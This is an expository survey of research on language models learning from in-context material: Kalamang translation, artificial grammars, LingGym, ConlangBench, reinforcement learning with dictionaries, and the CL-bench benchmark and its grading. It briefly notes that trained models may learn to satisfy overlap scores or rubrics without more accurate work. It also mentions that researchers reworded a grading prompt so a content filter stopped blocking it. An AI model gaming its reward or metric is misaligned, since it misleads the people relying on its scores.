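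The instructions may also have hurt the model's performance. Aycock and colleagues told Gemini to put the translation on the first line and explain its reasoning only afterwards. This made the answers easier to score, but it prevented the model from identifying each ending, finding the relevant rule and applying it in writing before translating. The restriction probably matters less when the model is given examples, because it can imitate them without spelling out a rule.

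Overlap scores make it even harder to detect a benefit from grammar. A translator who knows only the words for "dog", "fish" and "bite" will probably guess that the dog bit the fish, and when that guess is right, the object marker makes no difference to the translation. If the fish bit the dog, the marker would be essential, but a model that ignored it could still score 75 chrF. A good test of grammar would include many sentences that a reader who knew only the vocabulary would get wrong, and would check whether the model correctly translated the parts that depend on grammar.

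Aycock and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the small test set and reliance on one main model. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash because it could hold the whole book and cost much less than the Pro version. A smaller open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, could not fit the whole book into its context. When given the examples and explanations separately, it too did better with the examples, scoring 22.1 into English compared with 14.3 for the explanations. They also stress that their findings concern translation and do not show that models cannot understand books in general.

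### Results with newer models

More recent research has confirmed part of the pattern. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model that they had first trained on other languages to make better use of such materials. Its prompt contained dictionary entries, up to five parallel sentences and two passages from the grammar, and it reasoned in writing before it translated. They trained a separate version of the model for each combination of materials. On a scale of 0 to 100, the chrF scores were:

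| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Without the grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Without the sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Without the dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Removing the grammar lowered the model's score by 1.5 points for translation into Kalamang and barely changed it for translation into English, while removing either of the other materials lowered it by at least 7 points. The lack of written reasoning therefore probably doesn't fully explain the earlier result, at least for small models.

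The way the software chose grammar passages could also explain the small effect. It selected two passages whose characters resembled those of the sentence to be translated. This works well for finding dictionary entries, but the rule that verbs come last need not share any characters with the sentence it applies to, so the selected passages may often have contained no relevant rule. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) describes other research that identified finding the right rule as a bottleneck and found that models also struggle with complex rules.

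A model with four billion weights is also a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026, which can fit the whole book in context and reason about it at length. Researchers still use the benchmark, but often for other purposes. *Cartridges* (2025) and *Cartridges++* (2026) use it to test whether a compressed representation of a long document can replace the full text. In *Cartridges++*, the model translates 50 sentences into English using materials combined into a single document of 138,435 tokens. A high score on this version would show that the model had used the document, but not whether it had used the explanations of the grammar.

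Tests on more languages would also help, because the findings for Kalamang depend heavily on one book. *LingGym* (2025) provides suitable material, with hand-checked glossed sentences from the grammars of 18 languages. But real grammars mix rules with vocabulary and examples, and real sentences usually have several correct translations. Petty and colleagues avoided both problems with their artificial languages, and found that GPT-5 could translate short sentences almost perfectly from the rules of a small grammar.

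## Following explicit rules without worked examples

Petty and colleagues used their artificial languages to test whether a model can translate from rules alone. They gave the model a complete set of rules and a sentence to translate, but no example translations.

### One grammar for two languages

The rules form a synchronous context-free grammar. A context-free grammar builds a sentence by starting with the symbol S, for sentence, and replacing each symbol with other symbols or words until only words remain. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its symbol no matter what is next to it. In a synchronous grammar, each rule has two halves, one for each language, so the same steps build both a sentence and its translation.

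A small example covers a fragment of English and Japanese:

- S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩
- VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩
- NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩
- NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩
- VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩

NP stands for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase and VB for a verb. The rule for VP is the only one that changes the order. It puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. The grammar produces "I open the box" and its translation in five steps:

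| Rule applied | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| S → ⟨NP VP, NP VP⟩ | NP VP | NP VP |
| NP → ⟨I, watashi wa⟩ | I VP | watashi wa VP |
| VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩ | I VB NP | watashi wa NP VB |
| VB → ⟨open, akemasu⟩ | I open NP | watashi wa NP akemasu |
| NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩ | I open the box | watashi wa hako wo akemasu |

A translator has to work out which rules produced the English sentence, then apply the Japanese halves of those rules. The rules don't depend on meaning, and the grammar generates "the box open I" as readily as "I open the box", so a translator can't rely on knowing that people open boxes. This is an advantage over the Kalamang test, where a model could sometimes guess a sentence's meaning from its vocabulary.

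### The experiment

Petty and colleagues generated the vocabulary of each language from scratch, so no model could have seen the words in training. In one prompt, the model must translate *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. The supplied grammar pairs *sirlob* with *zatpuj*, *rofxew* with *tuvrol* and *livhuj* with *vacfaq*. The source language puts the subject first, then the verb, then the object, and the rules reverse this order in the target language, so the correct answer is *vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj*. Even this short sentence takes 15 rule applications, because the grammar follows linguistic theory and uses several intermediate symbols, some of which end in silent markers instead of words.

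They tested three versions of GPT-5 and three of Google's open Gemma 3 models, on sentences of 3 to 50 words. The prompt explained the notation and invited the model to write down intermediate steps. A model normally got credit only if its answer matched the known translation word for word. A second score ignored word order and measured only whether the model had used the right words.

### Longer word lists

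In the main experiment, the source language put the verb before the object and the target language put it after. The percentages of perfect translations were:

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 4.6 |
| 117 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 2.9 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

The Gemma models produced no perfect translations. Petty and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is keeping track of more rules and applying them correctly over longer derivations.

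However, the larger grammars do not seem to have more complicated rules. Of the 57 rules in the sample prompt's grammar, 37 cover sentence structure, small words such as articles and pronouns, and silent markers. The other 20 are pairs of verbs, nouns, names and adjectives, five of each. The other grammar sizes are all 37 plus a round number, such as 80, 800 or 8,000, so the larger grammars almost certainly have the same structure with more words. The decline therefore mostly reflects difficulty finding the right entries in a long word list. GPT-5's errors fit this explanation, since it often chose the wrong word from the target vocabulary, left a source word untranslated or omitted a word.

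The rate of decline also varied between experiments. In a separate test with the same two word orders and 8,026 rules, GPT-5 got 21.2 percent right. In another, with about 10,000 rules and the same word order in both languages, GPT-5 got 72.9 percent and GPT-5-mini got 68.3 percent. The reason for this large difference is unclear, so the table is not a reliable guide to how large a grammar a model can handle.

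Longer sentences were harder too. Averaged over all grammar sizes, GPT-5 perfectly translated 95.0 percent of the shortest sentences (about 5 or 6 words) and 73.4 percent of the longest (about 36 words). Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because one wrong word makes the whole translation count as wrong. A model that gets each word right 99.07 percent of the time, independently of the others, would score 95 percent on sentences of 5.5 words and 71 percent on sentences of 36.5 words. GPT-5 thus made no more errors per word in the longest sentences than in the shortest.

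Overlap scores conceal most of these failures. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5-mini got 1.3 percent of sentences right but scored 44 chrF++, higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash's 34.4 on Kalamang with the whole grammar book. The comparison is imperfect because a real sentence has many good translations, while each artificial one has a single correct answer. But it does show that a model can score in the forties while making a mistake in almost every sentence.

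### Word order

The word-order experiment is the best test of whether the models followed rules of grammar or only looked up words. The source language always had the order subject, verb, object. The target language had the same order, or put the verb last, or reversed the order completely. With the smallest grammar, which had 46 rules, the percentages of perfect translations were:

| Target order | GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | Gemma 3 12B |
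|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb, object | 99.6 | 89.2 | 37.1 |
| Subject, object, verb | 96.3 | 12.1 | 0 |
| Object, verb, subject | 98.3 | 8.3 | 0 |

GPT-5 did about equally well with all three word orders, even though about 40 percent of the world's languages normally put the verb last and fewer than 1 percent use the fully reversed order. This is strong evidence that it used the rules rather than habits from training.

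GPT-5-nano found all the right words in about 80 percent of the sentences that required a new word order, but usually arranged them wrongly. It could evidently look up words in the grammar but could not follow its rules for building sentences. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern at a lower level. Petty and colleagues' finding that word order has a negligible effect holds only for the stronger models, and even GPT-5-mini had some trouble. With 826 rules and the verb last, it chose all the right words in 73.3 percent of sentences but got both the words and their order right in only 55.0 percent.

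If researchers had tested only the weaker models, they might have concluded that language models cannot follow stated rules of grammar. The earlier Kalamang experiments used models from 2024 or models with a few billion weights, so their results may also partly reflect the weakness of the models tested.

### Verb endings and unfamiliar scripts

Verbs in many languages agree with their subjects, as in "I walk" but "she walks". In one pair of artificial languages, the source verb is always *lam*. Its translation is *toro* after a singular third-person pronoun and *toron* after a plural one, so the translator must check the subject to choose the ending.

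With 25 rules, GPT-5 translated 99.6 percent of sentences perfectly when neither language had such endings. That fell to 40.0 percent when only the source language had them, 40.8 percent when only the target language did, and 44.6 percent when both did. The researchers scored the target-only case leniently, accepting any form of the correct verb, even one that did not match its subject.

Petty and colleagues took this as a sign that agreement makes translation much harder, but the experiment is weak evidence that models struggle with agreement. Dropping an ending should be easy for a model that can reverse the order of a whole sentence. GPT-5-mini also had almost exactly the same scores as GPT-5, though it is normally much weaker with large grammars. When only the source language had endings, both models got 40.0 percent with 25 rules, 42.1 percent with 50 and 31.2 percent with 1,000. Two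 models of such different strength are very unlikely to fail equally often unless many of the failures came from the test itself. For instance, some sentences may have had several legitimate translations, of which the scoring accepted only one.

The researchers also varied the script of the target language. GPT-5 averaged 69 percent over the seven grammar sizes for Latin letters, with or without accents, 63 percent for Cyrillic and 64 percent for ordinary Hebrew. It scored zero for Hebrew with vowel points, the small marks added around the letters, at every grammar size and sentence length.

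The paper's explanation is that models tend to produce character sequences like those in their training data, even when the prompt contains the exact words they need. This is plausible because pointed Hebrew is rare. A score of exactly zero could also have a technical cause, because computers can store a letter and its marks in more than one order without any visible difference. Exact-match scoring would treat these versions as different unless the software standardised them first. GPT-5 still scored about 50 chrF++ with the smallest grammar, which means much of its output was correct.

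### What this changes about Kalamang

Petty and colleagues present their results as evidence against a finding by Aycock and colleagues that explanations of Kalamang grammar added almost nothing to translated examples. GPT-5 can clearly translate from rules alone, so the Kalamang result does not hold for every model and every kind of rule.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than this suggests. The artificial grammars include every word the translation needs, their rules are precise enough to apply mechanically, and GPT-5 could work through them before answering. Gemini had none of these advantages with the explanations of Kalamang grammar.

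Vocabulary was a major limit in both cases. GPT-5 had all the words it needed, but became less reliable at finding them as the list grew to several thousand entries, about as many as a real language requires.

The artificial task is also simpler than real translation because its grammars have no prepositional phrases and each source word normally has one fixed translation. Petty and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on one part of the task. They did not test whether adding a few worked examples would help with the larger grammars.

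How much the models learned is also debatable. The words and particular rules were new, but any large training collection will contain many grammars of the same context-free type, because programmers use them to define programming languages. GPT-5 applied a familiar method to new material, as a model does when it uses a standard financial formula with figures from a new report. It still met a demanding version of the transfer condition, because the prompt contained no translated sentences.

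### Passages from real grammars

*LingGym* tests models on grammar rules written in ordinary prose. It removes one word from an example sentence in a published grammar, and the model chooses the missing word from four options, with or without the book's paragraph explaining the example. The researchers blanked out the missing word and its gloss in that paragraph so the model could not copy the answer. One passage, on Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea, explains that a predicate adjective may take a form of "be" as an ending. The example sentence means "It will be good", and its word for "good" has such an ending.

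Adding the paragraph to the bare sentence raised the scores of all four models in this comparison by 12 to 20 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 33.0 to 52.8 percent, and Gemma 3 12B from 43.6 to 55.8. The models scored somewhat above the 25 percent expected from guessing even with the bare sentence alone. They may have seen parts of these books in training, since the source files are freely available online.

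Grammar passages on Kalamang hardly helped the model that Šnajdr and colleagues tested. It had four billion weights, fewer than these four models, but size does not fully explain the contrast. Gemma 3 4B, a model of similar size, gained about 11 points from the paragraph in a version of *LingGym* that also supplied glosses. An important difference is that *LingGym* always supplies the right paragraph, whereas software picked the Kalamang passages by their spelling. This fits the view that finding the relevant rule is a large part of the difficulty.

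The gain may not come entirely from applying rules, though. If a paragraph is about words for "also", a model can choose the option with that meaning without applying any grammar rules. The paragraph also helped less when the model already had an English translation and a gloss of the rest of the sentence, raising accuracy by only about 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B.

In some of the remaining errors, models chose words by meaning and ignored form. In a sentence from Komnzo, another language of Papua New Guinea, the missing word meant "with the tools here". The strongest model in the study, DeepSeek-R1 32B, chose *zane*, which means only "this here", instead of *zaneme*, which has the ending for "with". The benchmark never replaces the paragraph with worked examples, so it cannot show which is more useful.

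### Invented and borrowed vocabularies

Constructed languages offer another way to vary how much a model already knows. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects sentences from 21 of them, including Esperanto and Klingon. Sixteen take their vocabulary from natural languages. In Interlingua, for example, a sentence saying that all human beings are born free and equal includes the words *human*, *libere* and *equal*, which an English reader can largely guess. The other five have invented vocabularies. The same sentence in Kotava begins *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf*, which an English reader has no way to guess.

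For each word in a sentence, software added the dictionary entry with the closest spelling to the prompt, and the model translated the sentence into English. The average gains in chrF++ were:

| Model | Invented vocabulary | Borrowed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Dictionary entries helped more with languages whose vocabularies were invented than with those whose vocabularies were borrowed, as one would expect if models use a dictionary mainly to fill gaps in their stored knowledge. But the languages with invented vocabularies also left more room for improvement. Without dictionary entries, the open models in the study averaged 14.5 chrF++ when translating these languages into English, compared with 35.2 for the languages with borrowed vocabularies. The average for invented vocabularies also depends on only five languages, one of which, Láadan,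 has 223 sentence pairs in the whole collection.

The prompts contained no grammar rules, so the experiment tested only vocabulary. All 21 languages also existed before the experiment, and people have written about them online. Jeong and colleagues found that models did better on borrowed vocabularies, but not invented ones, when the language appeared more often in a training collection. Other researchers avoid this problem by designing a new language for the experiment, as Liu and colleagues (2025) did with Camlang.

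Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) tested grammar more directly in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*. According to Šnajdr and colleagues' summary, models have a measurable ability to learn constructed languages from descriptions of their grammar. Training on written reasoning greatly improved this ability, but the gains carried over to complex grammars only to a limited extent. Like the artificial grammar results, this suggests that models can use stated rules but become less reliable as the task gets harder.

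### Training a model to use language materials

A model that uses a dictionary or grammar poorly might improve with practice. Šnajdr and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights so that answers with a high reward become more likely. They wanted to teach the general skill of translating from reference materials, so they trained on one set of languages and tested on others.

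For each training sentence, the model received the same kinds of reference material as in the Kalamang test, where available, and wrote eight answers, each with its reasoning and a translation. The reward r for each was the chrF score of the translation, and the software compared it with the other seven:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The reward did not depend directly on the reasoning, so the model could find its own way of using the materials.

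For comparison, the researchers trained another copy by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct translation. Both copies learned from the same prompts, with about 23,600 sentence pairs from four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven other languages. The test covered translation from English into five languages that were not in the training set: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The average chrF scores for Qwen3-4B, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

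| Training | Without materials | With materials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 18 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12 | 27 |

After reinforcement learning, the model was no better at translating from its stored knowledge, but the materials raised its score by 15 points instead of 5. It had therefore learned to use them, not merely become better at these languages. A small Llama model showed the same pattern: the materials added 14 points before training, 9 after supervised fine-tuning and 24 after reinforcement learning.

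Supervised fine-tuning worked better than reinforcement learning on Romansh. It brought Qwen3-4B to 60 points, compared with 52, on the varieties in the training set, and it also scored higher on two related varieties held out of training. A user who needs only one language and has enough parallel sentences would do better with supervised fine-tuning.

The low score of 9 for the unseen languages probably exaggerates the general effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the Kalamang score with materials from 26 to 29, but reduced the Kachin score with materials to 1. The same model scored 18 on Kachin without materials, so knowing too little Kachin would not explain why it did so much worse with a dictionary. It may have stopped producing proper answers to long prompts in some of these languages, perhaps by translating into the wrong one.

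Two of the five test languages share a family with a training language, although Šnajdr and colleagues describe all five as coming from unrelated families. Their own list puts Wolof in the same family as Gyeli, and Kachin in the same family as Japhug. These relationships are distant, and Wolof and Kachin improved by about as much as the other three languages, 8 points on average, so family resemblance doesn't explain the gain.

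### Which materials produced the gain

On Kalamang, most of the benefit came from the dictionary and the parallel sentences, and very little from the grammar. On Romansh, the dictionary mattered most. The model scored 53.2 on two Romansh varieties from the training set with all the materials, 52.5 without the grammar, 52.2 without the parallel sentences and 44.8 without the dictionary. The researchers list a dictionary and parallel sentences but no grammar book for Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, so the improvement on those four languages apparently did not come from stated rules.

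Practice with the materials was also important. A model without reinforcement learning scored 26 when translating into Kalamang with all the materials. A model trained with reinforcement learning but given the materials only in the test scored 28, and one given them in both training and testing scored 35. Reinforcement learning alone therefore accounts for about 2 of the 9 points gained, and learning to work from the materials accounts for most of the rest.

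The reward and the test used the same overlap score, so the model may partly have learned to write translations that score well rather than more accurate ones. The researchers did not ask speakers to judge the results. One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold". The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that Rustam wants to wash and feels cold, while the fine-tuned model wrote only that he wants to wash his hands. The first translation is clearly better because it mentions the cold, but it still has the wrong tense and replaces "but" with "and".

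A better test of whether a model can learn to use grammar would repeat the training with the correct rule always in the prompt, as in *LingGym*, and reward the model only for getting the relevant word order or ending right. The artificial grammars would suit this test well because every sentence has a known answer and the smaller models have so much difficulty with the word-order rules.

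## Tests on invented laws, manuals and rule systems

Researchers have also tested models on invented statutes, manuals and rulebooks. These require more interpretation than artificial grammars, whose rules a program could apply mechanically.

The simplest of these tests is REPLIQA, Monteiro and colleagues' collection of fictional documents. Its questions, such as the one about the ransomware attack at Greenfield University, require careful reading but no new concept. In a harder test, the document would set out an unusual disciplinary code for the university, and the model would have to work out a particular student's penalty by applying the rules, because the code would not state the answer. Many CL-bench tasks are of this harder kind.

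### How CL-bench works

Dou and colleagues, from Tencent and Fudan University, released CL-bench in February 2026. It has 500 contexts, each made up of one or more documents, and 1,899 tasks. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The average input is about 10,400 tokens long, and the longest is 65,000. About half of the tasks come in sequences, where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

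The tasks fall into four categories. In domain knowledge reasoning, a model might have to decide a case under the laws of a fictional country. In rule system application, the model applies the rules of material such as new games, programming languages and technical standards. In procedural task execution, it follows a manual or a workflow. In empirical discovery and simulation, it works with experimental data, observations or a simulated environment, and may have to find the pattern on its own.

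The experts invented the content, altered real material, or chose real material so specialised or recent that models were unlikely to have learned it. The last method gives the weakest guarantee that the content is new to a model. Without the documents, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks.

Each task has its own rubric of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average and 114 at most. Another model, GPT-5.1 in all the main experiments, checks the answer against the rubric. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion.

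### A request for a drone delivery

One context contains the documentation for SkyNet Logistics, an invented drone delivery system. The model has to turn operators' requests into a sequence of commands, using only documented functions. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative.

An operator asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 with drone D-998, in gusting wind. The operator also insists on skipping the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that does not exist. The documentation describes `Safety_request_airspace()`, which is legally required. A good answer would therefore refuse the override and give a complete set of commands that includes the airspace request.

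Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, explaining that the override was undocumented. Its explanation mentioned an error code related to the airspace request, but the alternative it offered left out the request itself. It also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria, so the task counted as unsolved.

The two omissions are evidence of different weaknesses. The model had to learn from the documentation that this system requires an airspace request through that particular function. The drone's number and destination were in the operator's message, and a model could just as easily leave them out when using software it knew well. CL-bench counts either omission as a failure to learn from context.

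### Scores at launch and since

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all with reasoning turned on or set to high effort. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7 percent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 percent. By category, the percentages were:

| Category | Tasks | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | 663 | 18 | 25 |
| Rule system application | 566 | 17 | 24 |
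| Procedural task execution | 471 | 19 | 24 |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | 199 | 12 | 18 |

Dou and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last category to the difficulty of inducing laws from data, as opposed to applying stated rules. The scores by task type fit this explanation poorly. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 percent of the tasks based on experimental data, more than its overall average, but only 16.8 percent of those based on observational data. Most models scored below 11 percent on simulated environments.

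The category is also more mixed than its name suggests. In one task, the model receives the positions of an electron over time as it spirals through a magnetic field, and has to find the angle at which it entered. It can divide the first changes in position by the time elapsed, which gives a speed of 8.91 million metres per second along the field and 4.54 million across it. Then

angle = arctan(4.54 / 8.91) = 27.0°

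The data are new, but the formula is standard physics, so the model does not have to discover a law. Another task in the same category tests whether the model can read a statute. The model must use the supplied text of Ontario's regulation on elevators and similar devices to identify which organisation "the Corporation" refers to.

Models achieved some of their best results on explicit legal rules. In the laws and regulations part of rule system application, every model solved more than 29 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 percent. Legal advice, which Dou and colleagues place under domain knowledge, was harder because a model has to identify the parties, weigh the evidence and reach a judgment. Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower there than on regulations. On mathematical systems, most models scored below 15 percent. Models therefore seem relatively good at finding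 and applying a clearly stated provision.

Scores have since risen. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, charts the benchmark's public leaderboard results. In a separate comparison, *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, late September 2026) gives scores of 27.6 percent for Tencent's Hy4-preview and 27.0 percent for Kimi K3. The same developers' earlier models, HY 2.0 and Kimi K2, had scored 17.2 and 17.6 percent at launch.

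These figures don't show the limit of what current models can do, because the comparison includes no recent flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They also aren't exactly comparable with the launch scores, because Wu and colleagues had to change the brackets in the grading prompt to stop a content filter from blocking it. The benchmark has been public since February, so newer models may have been trained on it. Tencent, which developed the highest-scoring model, also helped create the benchmark.

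### Ignoring, misusing and misformatting

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have more than one. The models ignored something in the context in 55 to 66 percent of their failed answers, as Gemini did with the airspace request. In 60 to 66 percent, they used the material wrongly, which in the drone example might mean requesting airspace after take-off. Between 33 and 46 percent broke instructions about format. At most 3.3 percent were refusals to answer.

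Among failed tasks, higher-scoring models tended to ignore the context less often, while the share involving misuse was about the same for all models. Dou and colleagues take this to mean that even the most capable models still struggle to interpret and apply what they read. But stronger models also fail fewer tasks. Across all tasks, GPT-5.1 misused the context in about 47 percent and ignored it in about 42 percent. Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, misused it in about 55 percent and ignored it in about 57 percent. Stronger models therefore make both errors less often, with a larger difference in how often they ignore the context.

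Length is a large part of the problem. Most models solved about 25 to 35 percent of the tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens, but only 5 to 10 percent when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2 percent. Long contexts may also contain more complicated material, so length may not account for all of the decline. Still, a model can lose track of a rule in a long document even when the rule is familiar.

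More reasoning helped most models slightly. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2 percent at its lowest reasoning effort to 23.7 percent at its highest, and Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points. GPT-5.2 did no better, or did worse, on several kinds of task. The benefit tended to be larger with long contexts, perhaps because a model that writes out its reasoning can go back through the material.

### How much the grading lowers the score

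All-or-nothing grading makes a small rate of error very costly. If an answer has a probability p of meeting each of n criteria, and the criteria are independent, then

probability of solving the task = pⁿ

Tasks have about 17 criteria on average. A model that meets each criterion 92 percent of the time would solve only 24 percent of tasks with 17 criteria, almost exactly GPT-5.1's score.

In practice the criteria are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a document tends to miss several at once. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, had models write practice tasks for the same 500 contexts, with about 11 criteria per task. On the first set, GPT-5.1 met 90.0 percent of the criteria and solved 41.7 percent of the tasks. If the criteria had been independent, it would have solved about 31 percent. GPT-4.1 met 79.2 percent of the criteria and solved 18.2 percent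 of the tasks. The practice tasks were probably easier than those in CL-bench, but the results show that a model that solves a quarter of the tasks may still be getting most of each answer right.

The same arithmetic makes the no-document baseline less informative. A model that met 75 percent of the criteria without the document would still solve only about 0.8 percent of tasks with 17 criteria. The true share is probably well below 75 percent, since many criteria require details from the document, but a solving rate of 0.9 percent does not show that stored knowledge contributed almost nothing. Comparing the share of criteria met with and without the document would better measure how much the model learned from it.

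Some of the criteria also have little to do with learning. GPT-5.2 gave the correct angle for the electron but failed the task because it did not explain why it assumed the field ran along one axis, and did not state the units of the data columns, although it gave all its speeds in metres per second. The first objection is reasonable, since the instructions asked for a brief rationale, but the second is about presentation.

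The Ontario question is a more doubtful case. GPT-5.1 answered that the Corporation was the Technical Standards and Safety Authority, and added that the excerpt did not define the term. The instructions allowed the model to answer from memory if it said so, which it did. But the rubric required a direct quotation and a comparison of the Corporation's duties with those of "the director", neither of which the user had asked for, in under 150 words. It also required the organisation's exact name but penalised a name that the excerpt did not support. Most people asking the question would probably have been satisfied with the answer.

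In another task, the instructions made JSON, a structured data format, the default, and the user asked only what could be inferred from a set of sentences about pushing boxes. Doubao 1.6 replied in JSON, but the rubric required plain text. Unless an earlier message had asked for plain text, the JSON reply fit the instructions better than the rubric's requirement did. Doubao would have failed anyway because it also missed some of the content. Dou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate errors, so the examples don't show how common faulty criteria are.

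The published error rates put a limit on the effect of formatting. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 35.3 percent had a format error. Ignoring format would raise its score from 23.7 to about 51 percent if those answers had no other errors, and would leave it unchanged if they all had another error. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end of this range, because most failures involved ignoring or misusing the context.

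Dou and colleagues also did not measure how well people would do, because the experts who wrote the material could not be impartial test subjects and other people might lack the background to understand it. They suggest giving newcomers to a field a fixed time to study the documents. Without such a comparison, a score of 24 percent is hard to interpret, because a careful person might understand the drone manual perfectly and still forget one of 17 requirements.

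### Are unfamiliar documents harder?

Many of the documents in CL-bench are real, although its creators present it as a test of new knowledge. Wu and colleagues examined all 500 contexts and classed 277 as public documents, 36 as modified public documents and 184 (37%) as fictional. They could not classify the other three. They call this a rough, unofficial estimate. The mix is consistent with the benchmark's design, which allows specialised and recent material.

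A recent or specialised public document can still be new to a model, but some of the content is not obscure. The example criterion that Dou and colleagues give requires the production budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, as stated in one of the sources.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, solved 17.5 percent of the tasks on fictional or unclear contexts but only 9.0 percent of those on public documents, including modified ones. If novelty were the main difficulty, the model should have done worse on the fictional contexts.

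The two groups differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that novelty makes no difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks on public documents may be harder. Real statutes and research papers are often dense and badly organised, while an expert who invents a legal system for a test has reason to keep it manageable. The fictional contexts also have about 5.7 tasks each, compared with 2.7, so a few easy contexts could raise their average score considerably. The result does rule out using a low CL-bench score as direct evidence that models can't learn new concepts, because something other than novelty must account for much of the difficulty.

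A fairer comparison would ask the same questions about two versions of a document, one real and one altered. Wu and colleagues made such pairs to produce training data. They used a language model to rename people and organisations, change numbers, renumber sections and reorder lists. In one check, the model being tested answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. It scored close to zero without the document once the standard had been rewritten, because what it had memorised no longer matched the text. The missing comparison is between models' scores with the real version in context and their scores with the altered one.

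### Training on altered documents

Wu and colleagues altered 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and game manuals, and had models write questions and rubrics about them. A larger model, the teacher, answered each question once with the altered document and once without it. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of criteria it met in the two conditions, a question qualified for training only if

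p₊ ≥ 0.60, p₋ ≤ 0.30 and p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40

This check applies the no-document baseline to each question separately and gives credit for individual criteria, so it is more informative than the check on CL-bench. About a third of the questions failed at first, and the software then tried new ones for the same documents. The final set had 9,625 questions.

The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on the teacher's reasoning and answers, then used reinforcement learning with the share of criteria met as the reward. The percentages of CL-bench tasks solved were:

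| Contexts | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 9.0 | 12.2 | 14.1 |
| Fictional or unclear | 17.5 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| All | 13.7 | 22.8 | 24.6 |

A model with 35 billion weights slightly outscored its teacher, which has 2.4 trillion and solved 23.9 percent of the tasks. Training on altered public documents helped far more with fictional contexts than with public ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general way of reasoning from a supplied document. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of stored knowledge, fell slightly, so it had not simply acquired more facts.

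That conclusion is plausible, but the model may also have learned how to satisfy rubrics. The researchers modelled their material on CL-bench's categories. Their questions came with instructions about roles and formats similar to CL-bench's, and their rubrics included criteria for both. After fine-tuning, the model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 57.7 to 71.7. Better compliance with instructions would raise CL-bench scores even if the model understood new rules no better than before. If the fictional contexts have more such instructions, that could also explain why scores on them improved most.

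The effects of reinforcement learning suggest the same thing. The typical answer grew from about 1,500 tokens to 2,600, and a longer answer is more likely to include what a criterion requires. The model also failed about 2 percent more of the criteria against making things up. When the researchers penalised long reasoning, the score fell to 20.9 percent, below its level before reinforcement learning. Some of that drop may have occurred because the model had too little room to work out its answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of more thorough coverage.

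Selecting questions that depended on the document made only a small difference. In a test with 3,000 questions, a model trained on the selected ones scored 19.2 percent and one trained on unselected ones scored 17.8 percent. With 1,899 tasks, chance could produce a gap of that size.

The alterations mostly supply new names and numbers. They give models good practice in relying on the document, but less practice in learning rules with an unfamiliar structure, which a fictional legal system may require.

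### Having the model write its own guide

The experiments with hidden grids suggested asking a model to write out the underlying rules before using them. Si and colleagues tested a similar idea on CL-bench without changing the model's weights. Their system, Ctx2Skill, writes a short guide to the rules and procedures in each context, called a skill file. The model then receives this file along with the original documents.

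The system builds the guide over five rounds. In each round, the model writes five tasks about the documents, with rubrics, and another copy of the model tries to solve them using the current guide. GPT-5.1 grades the answers. The model then uses the failures to identify what the guide lacks and adds it. It also uses the solved tasks to work out how to write harder ones for the next round.

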